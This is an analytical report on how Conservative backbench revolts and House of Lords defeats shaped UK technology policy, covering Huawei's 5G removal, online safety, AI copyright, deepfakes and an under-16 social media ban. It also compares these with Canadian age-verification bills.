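British phone companies built 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, on top of 4G networks that contained a lot of Huawei equipment. Huawei supplied two-thirds of BT's 4G base stations and a third of Vodafone's, according to the Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020). Critics feared that the Chinese government could order the company to spy on the networks or disrupt them. Huawei denied that its equipment was a security risk.

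On 28 January 2020 Boris Johnson's government decided to let Huawei keep supplying Britain's telecoms networks, within limits. "High-risk vendors", a category that included Huawei, could not supply the core of the network, where software processes sensitive data. They could supply up to 35 per cent of the rest, such as masts and antennas, except at sensitive sites. The limits followed advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC told the Defence Committee that there was no case for excluding Huawei completely on cyber security grounds alone. The committee thought ministers clearly meant the decision to be final.

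The 35 per cent cap was hard to defend in debate. The former Conservative minister Owen Paterson said it was like letting prisoners build 35 per cent of a prison wall. The NCSC called the cap a judgement, not a scientific calculation, and two witnesses told the committee that it was close to Huawei's existing market share.

### The vote of 10 March 2020

The government had promised a law to enforce the limits but had not yet introduced one. The rebels therefore used the Telecommunications Infrastructure (Leasehold Property) Bill, which was meant to help broadband companies get into blocks of flats when the landlord did not reply. Iain Duncan Smith, the former Conservative leader, tabled an amendment that would have let a company use the new right of access only if it stopped using high-risk vendors after 31 December 2022. He admitted that this was not the correct bill for the purpose, but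 said his view was "any port in a storm".

ITV News' *Huawei* (2020) reported that 26 Conservative MPs had signed. They included two former cabinet ministers, David Davis and Damian Green, as well as Tom Tugendhat, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, and Graham Brady, who chaired the 1922 Committee of Conservative backbenchers. Whips have little to offer such MPs or threaten them with. Bob Seely, one of the organisers, said they were "laying down a marker" for the security bill to come. He also claimed, according to The New World, that for every MP likely to rebel, three or four more had taken their concerns to the whips. That would have meant more than 100 worried Conservatives, though Seely, as an organiser, had reason to exaggerate.

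Ministers tried to persuade the rebels to wait. A letter to Conservative MPs, which Nus Ghani published on her website, argued that the flats bill was the wrong place to deal with Huawei and promised the security bill by the summer. In the debate the digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, repeated that promise. He also promised that the NCSC would give evidence to more parliamentary committees and that Britain would work with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance to develop other suppliers before the next election.

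Duncan Smith also wanted the government to commit to removing high-risk vendors altogether, with a timescale. A junior minister had come close to making that commitment six days earlier, when he told MPs that the government would "work to move towards no involvement of high-risk vendors". The transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Consideration of Bill, as amended in the Public Bill Committee* (2020) shows that several rebels asked Dowden to say the same thing. He declined to repeat the minister's words, "lest they be misunderstood", and Duncan Smith forced a vote. At least one Conservative, Steve Brine, said he would not support the amendment because it belonged in a different bill.

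The government won by 306 votes to 282. The Irish Times' *Boris Johnson survives backbench rebellion on Huawei’s 5G role* counted 38 Conservatives who defied a three-line whip. Parallel Parliament lists 36 Conservatives on the losing side, along with 186 Labour members, 42 from the Scottish National Party, 11 Liberal Democrats and nine others. The two missing rebels may have been tellers, the MPs who count the votes and are left out of the totals. But the party figures add up to 284, two more than the official result, so the list contains some error.

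About 15 minutes earlier, the government had won a more typical vote on the same bill by 343 to 242, a margin of 101. That vote was on a Labour amendment about tenants' rights, which no Conservative supported. In the Huawei vote, the government's margin fell to 24.

The Spectator put the government's working majority at 87, so 44 rebels could have defeated it with the support of every opposition MP. The rebels were six short of that number. But five Democratic Unionist Party MPs voted with the government and about 25 other opposition MPs did not vote, so another 13 Conservatives would have had to change sides to defeat it.

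### The reversal in July

The rebels' position strengthened during the spring. Donaldson (2020), in *The U.K. may not let Trump-target Huawei build part of its 5G*, reported on 17 April that ministers had planned an information campaign to win over Conservative MPs before the vote on the security bill. Two people familiar with the government's thinking now believed the bill would be difficult, if not impossible, to pass. China's handling of the coronavirus pandemic had hardened opinion in the party. In public, the government said its position had not changed.

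On 15 May the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei. Nine days later the British government announced a new review of the company's role. On 14 July Dowden told MPs that phone companies could not buy Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and would have to remove any they already had by the end of 2027.

The government's official explanation for removing Huawei was new American sanctions. In *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, ministers said they had acted on new technical advice about the sanctions' effects. The NCSC published a summary of that advice. Earlier American sanctions, in 2019, had mostly covered products with more than 25 per cent American content, and Huawei had got round them by stockpiling parts and designing its own chips. The new rule covered chips that Huawei had designed or helped to design if they were produced with American software or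 machinery, anywhere in the world.

Huawei could comply with the rule in two ways. It could fit other companies' chips into equipment designed for its own chips, which the NCSC did not trust it to do safely. Or it could recreate chip design and manufacturing without American technology, which the NCSC called "a truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. The rule also threatened to stop Huawei from sending products and designs to the laboratory in Oxfordshire that checked its equipment for the British government. The NCSC therefore recommended that phone companies not use the redesigned equipment in 5G networks.

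The timing and content of the advice fit the official explanation. The NCSC had also said in January that further sanctions might change its assessment, so officials didn't invent this justification in July.

But the advice covers only part of what the government did. The NCSC was still willing to manage the risks of Huawei equipment already in the networks, including 5G equipment. It had considered removing all Huawei equipment from fixed and mobile networks and concluded that this would create much greater risks than it removed. It warned mainly against doing this quickly, so removing only the 5G equipment over seven years was consistent with its advice, though the advice did not call for it.

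Dowden gave MPs a different reason for the removal. In the transcript published as StreetGuide's *UK Telecommunications* (2020), he attributed the ban on purchases to the sanctions. He then said "I know that hon. Members sought a commitment" to take Huawei out of 5G altogether, and that the government had set a deadline for this reason. Ministers like to flatter backbenchers whose votes they need, so his words alone would be weak evidence of backbench influence. They count for more because the NCSC's advice does not explain the removal.

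The evening before, ten rebels had written to Johnson and claimed to speak for 60. According to The Guardian's *UK's expected U-turn on Huawei fails to satisfy Tory rebels* (2020), they made their support for the security bill conditional on ending Huawei's role. Nobody published the other 50 names. If the figure was right, the rebels had well over the 44 they needed with a united opposition. On the March turnout, 24 more Conservatives changing sides would have reversed the result, to a government defeat by 306 to 282.

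Commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. Forsyth, in The Spectator, thought the prospect of defeat in the Commons was perhaps the most important reason for the change. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, attributed the change more to the effect of sanctions on supply than to a fundamental rethink of technical security. The Institute for Government's *The Huawei U-turn will have wide repercussions* also pointed to "a blowtorch of pressure from Washington" and to China's more aggressive behaviour abroad. The Taipei Times (2020) carried a report that British officials had privately told Huawei the ban was partly "geopolitical" and followed pressure from Donald Trump, then president.

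*The United Kingdom's Policy U-Turn on Huawei*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the reversal to about a week after the sanctions. If that is right, ministers had chosen the direction well before the NCSC finished its work, and the sanctions may have been useful to them as well as alarming. The BBC's security correspondent, quoted by the Defence Committee, wrote in May that a technical review could offer the government a way out of its January decision.

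The ban on new equipment would probably have come without a revolt, since the NCSC's advice was enough to explain it. The revolt might also have forced a change without the sanctions, because ministers already doubted in April that they could pass their own bill. The rebels most plausibly made a difference to the deadline for removal. Dowden said that removal would cost hundreds of millions of pounds and delay 5G further, on top of the two years of delay and costs of up to £1.5bn from the January limits and the purchase ban.

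The rebels did not get the deadline they wanted for removing Huawei. Duncan Smith's amendment would have set a deadline of 2022, and by July Seely was asking for 2025 or 2026. BT's chief executive wanted seven years, though he said the company could probably do it in five. The government gave the industry slightly more than seven. The rebels had also wanted Huawei removed from the older 3G and 4G networks, but the government set no deadline for those.

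Dowden had also missed his promise to introduce the security bill before the summer. He introduced it in November 2020, and it became the Telecommunications (Security) Act a year later. The Act lets ministers restrict a supplier on national security grounds, but it doesn't mention Huawei or 2027. In October 2022, ministers used this power to order 35 network operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G by the end of 2027. That deadline is a year away, but the operators have been replacing the equipment, so the change has reached the last of the five levels of effect.

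### Prison for technology managers

The Online Safety Bill, which the government introduced in March 2022, required social media companies and search engines to deal with illegal content and protect children from harmful material. The regulator Ofcom could fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Managers could face prosecution only in narrow circumstances, mainly if the company withheld information from Ofcom or misled it.

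A joint committee of MPs and peers from several parties had already asked for more in December 2021. It proposed that each large company name a senior "safety controller", who could be prosecuted for repeated and systemic failures. The government did not accept this. Labour called for wider liability as the bill went through the Commons in 2022, also without success.

In January 2023 two Conservative backbenchers, Miriam Cates and Bill Cash, tabled a new clause for the bill's final day in the Commons. The clause would have made it a crime for a company to breach its duties to protect children. A senior manager who had agreed to the breach, knowingly allowed it or caused it by neglect could have been jailed for up to two years. Nearly 50 Conservatives signed, including Duncan Smith and the former home secretary Priti Patel, and Labour said it would vote for the clause.

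Rishi Sunak's government had a working majority of just under 70, so about 35 rebels could have defeated it. If all the signatories had joined a united opposition in voting for the clause, the government would have lost by about 30 votes. Sunak had already retreated from revolts over housing targets and onshore wind farms in the previous two months, which must have encouraged the signatories.

On 16 January, the evening before the debate, the culture secretary, Michelle Donelan, agreed to add a new offence to the bill in the Lords. Cates and Cash withdrew their clause, and the bill passed the Commons the next day. Donelan said the offence would apply to managers who had consented to or connived in ignoring enforceable requirements, but not to those who had tried in good faith to comply. The technology industry had warned that a broad offence would put companies off investing in Britain.

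The government tabled its own version in the Lords that summer, and the bill became the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The offence is in section 138.

| | Clause by Cates and Cash | Online Safety Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must have done | Breached a duty to protect children | Failed, without reasonable excuse, to take steps that Ofcom ordered after finding a breach |
| Subjects covered | Content harmful to children | Content harmful to children, and child sexual abuse |
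| Managers at risk | Those who consented, connived or were neglectful | The same |
| Maximum sentence | Two years in prison | Two years in prison |

The first row matters most. Suppose a video app keeps recommending films about self-harm to 13-year-olds because its managers will not pay for proper age checks. Under the clause by Cates and Cash, prosecutors could have charged the company and those managers for that failure. Under the Act, Ofcom must first investigate, give the company a chance to respond, decide that it has broken its duty and order it to introduce the checks. The company commits the offence only if it disobeys that order, so managers who ignore the problem for years cannot be charged with this offence if they comply once Ofcom orders them to.

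The government's version is weaker, but it may be easier to use. The duties to protect children require "proportionate" measures, and a prosecutor would find it hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company's measures fell short of that standard. Proving that a company ignored a specific order is much simpler.

There appears to have been no prosecution under section 138 so far. That is unsurprising, since the main duties to protect children took effect only in July 2025 and each case has to go through Ofcom first. Ofcom began fining companies under the Act that autumn. The revolt won a concession and a section in the Act, and the threat of prison may already make managers more careful about Ofcom's orders, but nobody has shown that it does.

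### What gave the rebels their leverage

In both cases, the number of government MPs who rebelled was close to the number needed to defeat the government. In March 2020 the Huawei rebels were slightly short, so the government offered promises and risked a vote. In January 2023 the online safety rebels had more than enough names, so the government conceded before the debate began.

Both groups also had a bill to amend. Cates and Cash had the better one, because their clause plainly belonged in a bill about online safety. The Huawei rebels had to attach their amendment to a bill about blocks of flats, which gave ministers an argument for delay and Conservatives like Brine a reason to stay loyal. But that bill also let the rebels show how many they were months before the security bill that mattered most.

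Each group asked for one specific change that ministers could make and still pass the rest of the bill. A short amendment can still be expensive, as the cost of replacing Huawei equipment shows. But a specific request is harder for ministers to evade, because MPs can easily tell whether they have agreed to a date or an offence. Conservative MPs could also rebel over national security and children's safety without seeming disloyal to their voters.

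These coalitions were only loosely cross-party, since the organisers were Conservatives and the signatures came mostly from one party. Labour's front bench decided how its members would vote, and its backbenchers mostly followed. In the Huawei debate, Davis, Green and Tugendhat all interrupted Labour's spokesperson to attack the party or its record, then voted with her an hour or two later.

The opposition supplied about 246 of the 282 votes for Duncan Smith's amendment, and without them the 36 rebels would have been no threat. The rebels couldn't take opposition support for granted, as the Conservatives who voted for a European referendum in 2011 had found.

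Cross-party agreement achieved little before the revolts began. On online safety, a joint committee of MPs and peers from several parties wanted managers to be liable, and so did Labour. The government rejected both proposals in 2022, then accepted a narrower version once nearly 50 of its own MPs had signed an amendment.

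## Defeats in the House of Lords: AI and copyright, deepfakes and children's social media

The Conservatives who rebelled over Huawei and online safety had to win over dozens of their party's MPs. Peers can defeat a government much more easily, but MPs can reverse the defeat within a day. The government wholly or substantially accepted only about 40 per cent of the defeats that Russell and Sciara studied.

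Since 2017, peers from several parties have led campaigns for a code to protect children's data, a duty on AI developers to reveal what they train on, an offence of making sexually explicit deepfakes, and a ban on social media for under-16s.

### The children's code

The earliest of these campaigns began in 2017, when Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords as an independent crossbencher, proposed an amendment to the Data Protection Bill. It required the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, to write a code for online services that children are likely to use. Peers from the main parties supported the amendment and ministers agreed to it, so it became part of the Data Protection Act 2018 without a government defeat or a dispute between the two Houses.

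The age-appropriate design code, often called the Children's Code, took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply. It has 15 standards. For example, services should give children high privacy settings by default and should not nudge them into giving up more data. The commissioner uses the code, though it is not a statute, to judge whether a company has broken data protection law, which carries large fines.

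Several companies changed their products in the last weeks of that year. Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s, YouTube turned off autoplay for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late at night. American politicians were pressing the same companies at the time, so the code was probably not the only reason, but the timing and content of the changes fit the code well. The law firm DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2026) lists the code with newer rules that also apply.

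### Five defeats over AI and copyright

AI developers train their models on enormous numbers of books, articles, pictures and songs. Copying a work in the UK usually requires the copyright owner's permission, but owners can rarely tell whether a developer has copied their work. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the government consulted on four options: leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, let developers copy freely, or let them copy unless the owner had opted out. It said it preferred the opt-out.

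Kidron wanted developers to disclose what they had used. There was no AI bill to amend, so she chose the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered matters such as digital identity and the sharing of customer data. Chris Bryant, by then the data minister, objected that the bill was "never intended to be about artificial intelligence, intellectual property and copyright", according to the law firm Wiggin.

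Peers approved the fullest surviving version of her demand on 19 May 2025, and UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) prints it in full. Ministers would have had to make regulations for any company offering an AI model to a significant number of British users. The company would have had to give copyright owners enough information to identify which of their works it had used and how it had got them. A novelist could then have learned that a developer had trained a model on a copy of her book from a pirate site, and could have asked for payment or sued.

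The Lords votes in the table are official figures. The Commons count for 3 June comes from Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025), and the other two Commons counts come from press reports.

| Date in 2025 | House | Vote | What members decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Lords | 145–126 | Add copyright duties for AI developers |
| 12 May | Lords | 272–125 | Demand transparency rules, after MPs had removed the first set of duties |
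| 14 May | Commons | 297–168 | Refuse because of the cost |
| 19 May | Lords | 289–118 | Send back a reworded demand |
| 22 May | Commons | 195–124 | Refuse because of the cost |
| 2 June | Lords | 242–116 | Ask for a ministerial statement and a draft bill |
| 3 June | Commons | 317–185 | Refuse the statement as unnecessary |
| 4 June | Lords | 221–116 | Insist on the statement and draft bill |

The government could refuse Kidron's amendments twice in May without arguing about copyright. The only official reason the Commons gave for the second refusal, as recorded by UK Parliament, was that the amendment "would involve charges on public funds". By convention, peers could not send back the same text, so Kidron revised hers after the first refusal to address the cost, as the magazine publishers' association PPA explained. After the second, she stopped asking for regulations and instead, in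 the amendment of 2 June, asked for a minister's view on the scale of copyright infringement and a draft bill, which the government would not have had to pass.

Her support shrank even though she was asking for less. Between 19 May and 4 June, votes for her side fell from 289 to 221, while the government's hardly changed. Conservative votes fell from 123 to 83 and crossbench votes from 67 to 51, but Liberal Democrat support held steady. Only five Labour peers rebelled on 4 June, compared with 18 in May. Of those 18, three voted with the government again and 12 did not vote.

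The vote on 4 June was nevertheless the one that put the bill at risk. Peers had insisted on the same amendment, so the bill would have died if the Commons had simply rejected it again. Ministers could not have used the Parliament Acts to save it because it had started in the Lords. But they could still propose an alternative, as the Labour peer Kevin Brennan pointed out during the debate (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)), and they did so six days later.

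The government's alternative made only small changes. In May it had already added duties to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, both within 12 months. It now cut the deadline to nine months and promised a progress statement within six (Vaz, 2025). Peers agreed on 11 June. The Act's three sections on AI and copyright therefore impose no requirements on AI developers.

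### Whether the campaign changed the government's preferred option

The government published both documents on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. The impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (UK government, 2026), gave only an "illustration" of each option's likely costs and benefits and listed where ministers needed more evidence. The report mattered more, because in it the government gave up the opt-out. The lawyer Fairhurst (2026) wrote in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* that the government had "essentially binned all of its options" and would wait to see what happened in the courts, the economy and other countries.

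The courts may not help them much. The picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London but dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial (DLA Piper, 2026).

Kidron's clause failed, but the government abandoned the policy she was fighting. The timing suggests her campaign had some influence. The government's first defeat came in January 2025, while the consultation was still open, and by May the press was reporting that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, no longer favoured the opt-out. The Act then required ministers to set out their position by a fixed date, though they might have preferred to say nothing.

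However, any government might have retreated from a proposal as unpopular as the opt-out, even without the votes in the Lords. In its progress statement of December 2025, the government reported that only 3 per cent of respondents to its online survey supported the opt-out, while 88 per cent wanted developers to need a licence in every case. Many respondents worked in the creative industries, so the survey did not measure public opinion, but it showed ministers how much opposition they would face. Famous musicians and most of the newspapers were also campaigning against the proposal.

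The defeats most likely made the government's retreat earlier and more public. They also caused delay, which helped copyright owners more than it appeared to, because the opt-out needed a new law and the existing rules protected them until the government passed one. The campaign failed to win what Kidron asked for, but it was a successful defence against what the government had been planning. Dür warns that researchers may miss this kind of success.

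Copyright owners still have no right to know which works AI developers have used. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty of disclosure, and in August 2026 the government replied that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a wider review. In October Caroline Dinenage, the chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to ministers to ask when that review would appear (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked which minister was responsible for the subject, and when the government would start a consultation on digital copies of people's voices and faces that it had planned for the summer.

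### How a deepfake offence changed bills

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that software has made or altered to look or sound like a real person. By 2024, sharing a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent was an offence in England and Wales, but making one was not. In September 2024, Charlotte Owen, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill that would have made it an offence to make such images, to ask others to make them, or to take real sexually explicit pictures without consent.

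The Lords passed her bill, but it got no further than its formal first reading in the Commons in February 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL]*. Private members' bills from the Lords usually stall in the Commons.

While her own bill was still in the Lords, Owen proposed its deepfake provisions as an amendment to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The amendment paper shows that her three co-signatories were a Labour peer, a Liberal Democrat and Kidron. The four signatories matched the combination that the former Conservative frontbencher recommended to Russell and colleagues.

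Labour had promised in its manifesto to make creating these images a crime, and ministers planned to do so in a later bill on crime and policing. On 28 January 2025, the day of Kidron's first victory, a minister told peers that the government would use the data bill instead and would follow Owen's approach on many of the main points. The minister attributed the change to talks with peers and others (Parallel Parliament, *Report (2nd Day) (Continued)*, 2025).

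The most important issue was whether prosecutors would have to prove motive. Under the government's first plan, they would have had to show that the accused wanted sexual gratification or meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. Owen wanted the offence to depend on consent instead, and the government accepted this. If a student makes a fake nude picture of a classmate and says it was a joke, prosecutors may find it hard to prove his motive, but they can easily establish that she didn't agree to it.

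Its text still fell short of Owen's when peers debated it that February. It did not cover someone who asks another person, or a website, to make the image. It also did not allow a prison sentence for making one, although the government intended to allow prison for taking a real picture without consent. Owen complains in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) that the law would punish fly-tipping more heavily than making such an image.

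By the time the bill became law, the government had added the missing offence of requesting an image, as the heading of *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 138* (2025) shows. The section also covers "intimate" images, whereas an earlier government draft covered "sexual" ones. It leaves out Owen's proposed offence of taking real pictures, which ministers kept for the crime bill.

Since the government had promised a deepfake offence anyway, Owen's campaign should get credit only for the better wording and the earlier date. The crime bill was still going through the Lords in late February 2026, eight months after the data bill became law. Part of that head start was lost because ministers did not bring the offence into force until early 2026, after an outcry over people using the chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of women. It is too soon to tell whether the offence deters people.

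Owen then used the same method in the debates on the crime bill, tabling an amendment on the removal of intimate images from websites. In response, a minister promised government amendments requiring technology companies to have measures to take down reported images within 48 hours (transcripts in Parallel Parliament, *7 Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge debates involving the Ministry of Justice*). Peers have also tried to amend the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI emergencies.

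### A social media ban for under-16s

In December 2025 Australia stopped under-16s from having accounts on ten large social media platforms. John Nash, a Conservative peer and former education minister, proposed a similar ban for Britain as an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, at first opposed an outright ban. According to Coast FM's *Logging off* (2026), pressure from the opposition and his own backbenchers was making that position hard to hold. The government announced a consultation the day before the Lords voted.

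Nash won that vote by 261 to 150 on 21 January 2026. In March MPs rejected his amendment by 307 to 173 and offered ministers a broad discretionary power to restrict children's access to online services. Peers defeated the government again on 25 March, by 266 to 141, and on 20 April, by 284 to 158. MPs reversed both defeats within weeks, the second after two days by 260 to 161.

By April, Nash had made his demand more flexible. The text in UK Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) let ministers bar under-16s from whole services or only from particular features. But it still required them to act, with draft regulations due within eight months of the Act and the rules in force within a year.

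The decisive exchange took place on 27 April, two days before the session ended. The government offered to change "may" to "must", which would require ministers to use their new power after the consultation. Nash replied that this was "not a 'must' to do anything very specific" (Parallel Parliament, *Commons Reasons and Amendments*, 2026). By his count, ministers would also have 36 months to lay the first regulations. Peers supported him by 316 votes to 165, their largest majority on the subject.

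Later the same day the government cut the maximum to 21 months. It would publish a progress report within three months and lay regulations within a further 12, with one possible extension of six. It also promised some restriction on age or features for under-16s whatever the consultation found. Laura Trott, for the Conservatives, called this "a huge step forward", according to Digital Watch's *UK House of Commons backs amendments in lieu on Children’s Wellbeing Bill*. The next day the Liberal Democrats sought a tighter deadline without Conservative support and lost by 181 votes to 91.

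The minister in the Lords, Jacqui Smith, said that peers had "materially shaped the Government's approach" (Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026)). The voting record supports her, since the government shortened its own deadline by 15 months within hours of losing a vote. The Act still contained no ban and did not mention 16 as an age limit.

The ban came from Starmer's ministers, who announced on 15 June that they would follow the Australian model and also set a minimum age of 18 for AI chatbots that simulate romantic partners. More than 116,000 people had responded to the consultation, and nine in ten parents had supported a ban, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). People who respond to a consultation tend to feel strongly about the issue, so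 support among all parents may be lower.

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July, kept the policy. His government laid the regulations before Parliament on 8 December 2026, and the ban is due to start on 26 May 2027. In *Childhood first* (2026), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport expects the ban to cover platforms including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and X. Ofcom will publish the final list of platforms in May and will be able to fine companies that do not enforce the rules.

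The result is very close to the amendment that MPs rejected in April. Nash's deadline for draft regulations would have fallen at the end of December 2026. The government met it about three weeks early, but will bring the rules into force about four weeks after the deadline he set for that. Under the Act, ministers could have waited until January 2028 just to lay the regulations.

Starmer might well have decided on the ban without pressure from Nash and the other peers. Australia had already shown that a government could impose one, and more than 60 Labour MPs had backed the idea by January, according to the BBC's *Lords back UK social media ban for under-16s* (2026). In March a jury in Los Angeles found that Meta and Google had designed addictive products that harmed a young woman's mental health. But the Act ruled out the easiest alternative, which was to consult and then do nothing.

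Nash's coalition was also less of a backbench effort than Kidron's. A ban was official Conservative policy, and the Conservative Party's *Conservatives win first step in protecting kids online* (2026) referred to the amendment as "our" amendment. Conservatives cast 170 of the 284 votes for it on 20 April, and only three Labour peers rebelled.

Some of the new rules may be easy to avoid. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson Anna Sabine said that children could still scroll without an account and that games such as Roblox had escaped age checks (Self, 2026, *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*). The government says it will deal with browsing without an account in further regulations by May.

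### Why the demands fared differently

All four campaigns won attention and promises from ministers. They differ on the three higher levels of effect.

| Campaign | Concession | Enacted text | Effect in practice by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's code | Ministers accepted the proposal | Duty on the regulator to write a code | Companies changed default settings |
| AI and copyright | Reports with a deadline | Duties to publish the reports | No disclosure; the opt-out is no longer preferred |
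| Deepfakes | Earlier bill, test based on consent | Offences of making and requesting images | In force, but deterrent effect unknown |
| Social media | A duty to act, with a deadline | Duty to make regulations | None yet; ban due in May 2027 |

Cost to industry only partly explains these outcomes. The deepfake offence passed easily, and it costs AI developers very little because it punishes the people who make and request the images. The proposal to make developers disclose their training data failed, and it could have exposed them to lawsuits and licence fees on millions of works. But the government adopted a social media ban for children, even though it takes customers away from some of the largest companies in the world.

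Ministers' existing aims matter more. They had promised voters a deepfake offence and had no objection to the children's code. On copyright, peers were asking them to put a burden on the AI companies whose investment ministers were trying to attract. The prime minister initially opposed the social media ban, but it did not conflict with any larger plan of his, so he could change his mind with little political damage.

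Public support helped him do so. Parents all over the country worry about their children's phones, and every MP hears from them. The copyright campaign had famous supporters, but the issue directly affected far fewer voters. The petition for compulsory disclosure had about 10,500 signatures towards the end of its run, far short of the 100,000 at which the Commons considers a debate.

There was a similar difference among Labour MPs. The 60 who favoured a social media ban were nearly enough to defeat the government by themselves. When the Commons rejected Kidron's amendment on 22 May 2025, Beyond the Vote (2025) found no notable rebels. In the Lords the pattern was reversed, with 18 Labour rebels backing Kidron in one vote and only three backing Nash. A government seems to worry more about unease among its MPs than among its peers in the Lords, which makes sense because only the MPs can keep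 it in office.

Nash could put more pressure on the government than Kidron because the session was about to end. Bills that are unfinished at the end of a session normally fall, and on 27 April the government had two days left to save a large bill on schools and children. In June 2025 the session had more than ten months to run, so ministers could keep sending the data bill back. Kidron could have matched Nash's pressure only by threatening to destroy the bill, and she and her allies had told the House that they did not want to do that.

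### Whether peers should give way

Ministers argued throughout that an unelected House should not hold out against an elected one. During the copyright dispute, a minister told peers that the industries wanted "certainty, not constitutional crises" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)). In April 2026 Smith reminded the Lords that they had reached a third round on the schools bill. Even the Conservative leader in the Lords generally thought peers should give way sooner than that. MPs had by then voted on the ban three times, so they had not overlooked it.

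The usual reply is that peers give the Commons time to think again rather than overrule it. The social media case supports this. When MPs first rejected the ban in March, the consultation had been open for only a few days. By the end of April it had received 55,000 responses, and the government was offering terms it had refused earlier. Smith, a former MP, conceded in the same speech that the Lords had an advantage in being able to scrutinise proposals in detail and "push successfully for revision".

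The argument works less well for copyright. Peers sent the question back to the Commons four times in just over three weeks, but MPs heard much the same speeches each time and Labour MPs did not change their position. The useful delay came after the peers had given in, when the reports they had secured gave ministers nine months to reconsider the opt-out.

Holding out also puts the rest of a bill at risk. On 4 June 2025 the technology minister Margaret Jones listed the measures that would fall with the data bill if neither House gave way (Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reason* (2025)). They included the offence of making intimate deepfakes, which Owen had spent nine months getting into law and Kidron herself had co-sponsored.

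## Evidence from Canada, Australia and New Zealand

The British cases all took place under much the same rules, so comparing them cannot show which rules matter. Canada, Australia and New Zealand allow some comparison because their parliaments follow the Westminster model but differ in how often the government has a majority, what any second chamber can do, how people vote and how a member's bill gets time. They have also dealt with similar proposals on pornography, deepfakes and children's social media.

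### How the rules differ

Canada elects MPs by constituency, as Britain does, but its governments often lack a majority. The Liberals failed to win one in 2019, 2021 and 2025. A draw decides the order in which MPs' bills are considered, but a bill that has already passed the appointed Senate can be added to the list without a draw once an MP sponsors it.

Australian governments usually have a majority in the House of Representatives but not in the Senate, which is elected by proportional representation and can reject a government bill outright. A House committee, rather than a lottery, chooses which members' bills get time.

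New Zealand has a single chamber, and its proportional voting system usually produces coalition governments. Its ballot for members' bills draws the bills themselves rather than the members who may introduce them, as in Britain's. Since 2020 a bill has been able to skip the ballot if 61 members who hold no government post support it, whereas in Britain no number of signatures on a motion forces a debate. Neither the government nor the opposition had 61 eligible members in the parliament elected in 2023, so a bill needed support from both to skip the ballot.

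### Canada's bills on pornography and age

Julie Miville-Dechêne, an independent Canadian senator, has introduced three bills to make commercial pornography sites check that their users are adults. The second, S-210, passed the Senate in spring 2023. It did not specify how sites should check, according to Biometric Update's *Canada makes another move towards age verification for porn sites*.

On 13 December 2023 the House of Commons approved Bill S-210 at second reading by 189 votes to 133. The Liberal government opposed it but had no majority. The Conservatives, the Bloc Québécois and the New Democrats supported the bill, as did some Liberal backbenchers.

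Despite that victory, S-210 did not become law. It had only its third reading in the House left, according to ARPA Canada, a Christian campaign group that supported it, but it fell when the session ended in January 2025 (CANTECH Law, *Online age verification (and site blocking) Bill is back in the Senate*, 2025). The House's earlier vote did not carry over, so Miville-Dechêne had to start again in the Senate.

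Her new bill, S-209, took almost a year to pass the Senate, with ten committee meetings between its introduction on 28 May 2025 and its third reading on 15 April 2026 (Parliament of Canada, *Protecting Young Persons from Exposure to Pornography Act*, 2025). It reached the House on 30 April and was added to the list of bills awaiting debate the same day. Charlotte Owen's deepfake bill, by contrast, stalled as soon as it reached the British Commons.

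The delay also gave the bill's supporters time to answer some objections. S-209 covers only visual material and requires an independent third party to check ages and then destroy the data. The privacy commissioner had criticised earlier versions but was satisfied with this one, according to a third-reading speech published by the Senate of Canada. The same speech describes a change less welcome to campaigners, which lets the government decide when the law comes into force. The bill could therefore pass but have no effect for years.

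The House debated S-209 on 24 September 2026 and had sent it to committee by 28 October. The government had introduced its own online safety bill, C-34, in June. C-34 would require age checks on some services and restrict under-16s' access to social media. In openparliament.ca's debate transcript, *Protecting Young Persons from Exposure to Pornography Act*, Taleeb Noormohamed, who speaks for the AI minister in the House, said that much of the senator's proposal had "inspired some of this work". Andréanne Larouche of the Bloc called the Liberals' change of position "a complete 180" because they had voted against S-210.

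Noormohamed's remark is weak evidence that Miville-Dechêne changed the government's mind. He was arguing that the government's bills were a better way to regulate, so praising her ideas suited him. The Liberals had also introduced an online harms bill in February 2024, which fell at the same time as S-210. But they had opposed S-210 partly on privacy grounds and now proposed age checks with privacy safeguards much like those in S-209. Her three bills probably helped bring about that change.

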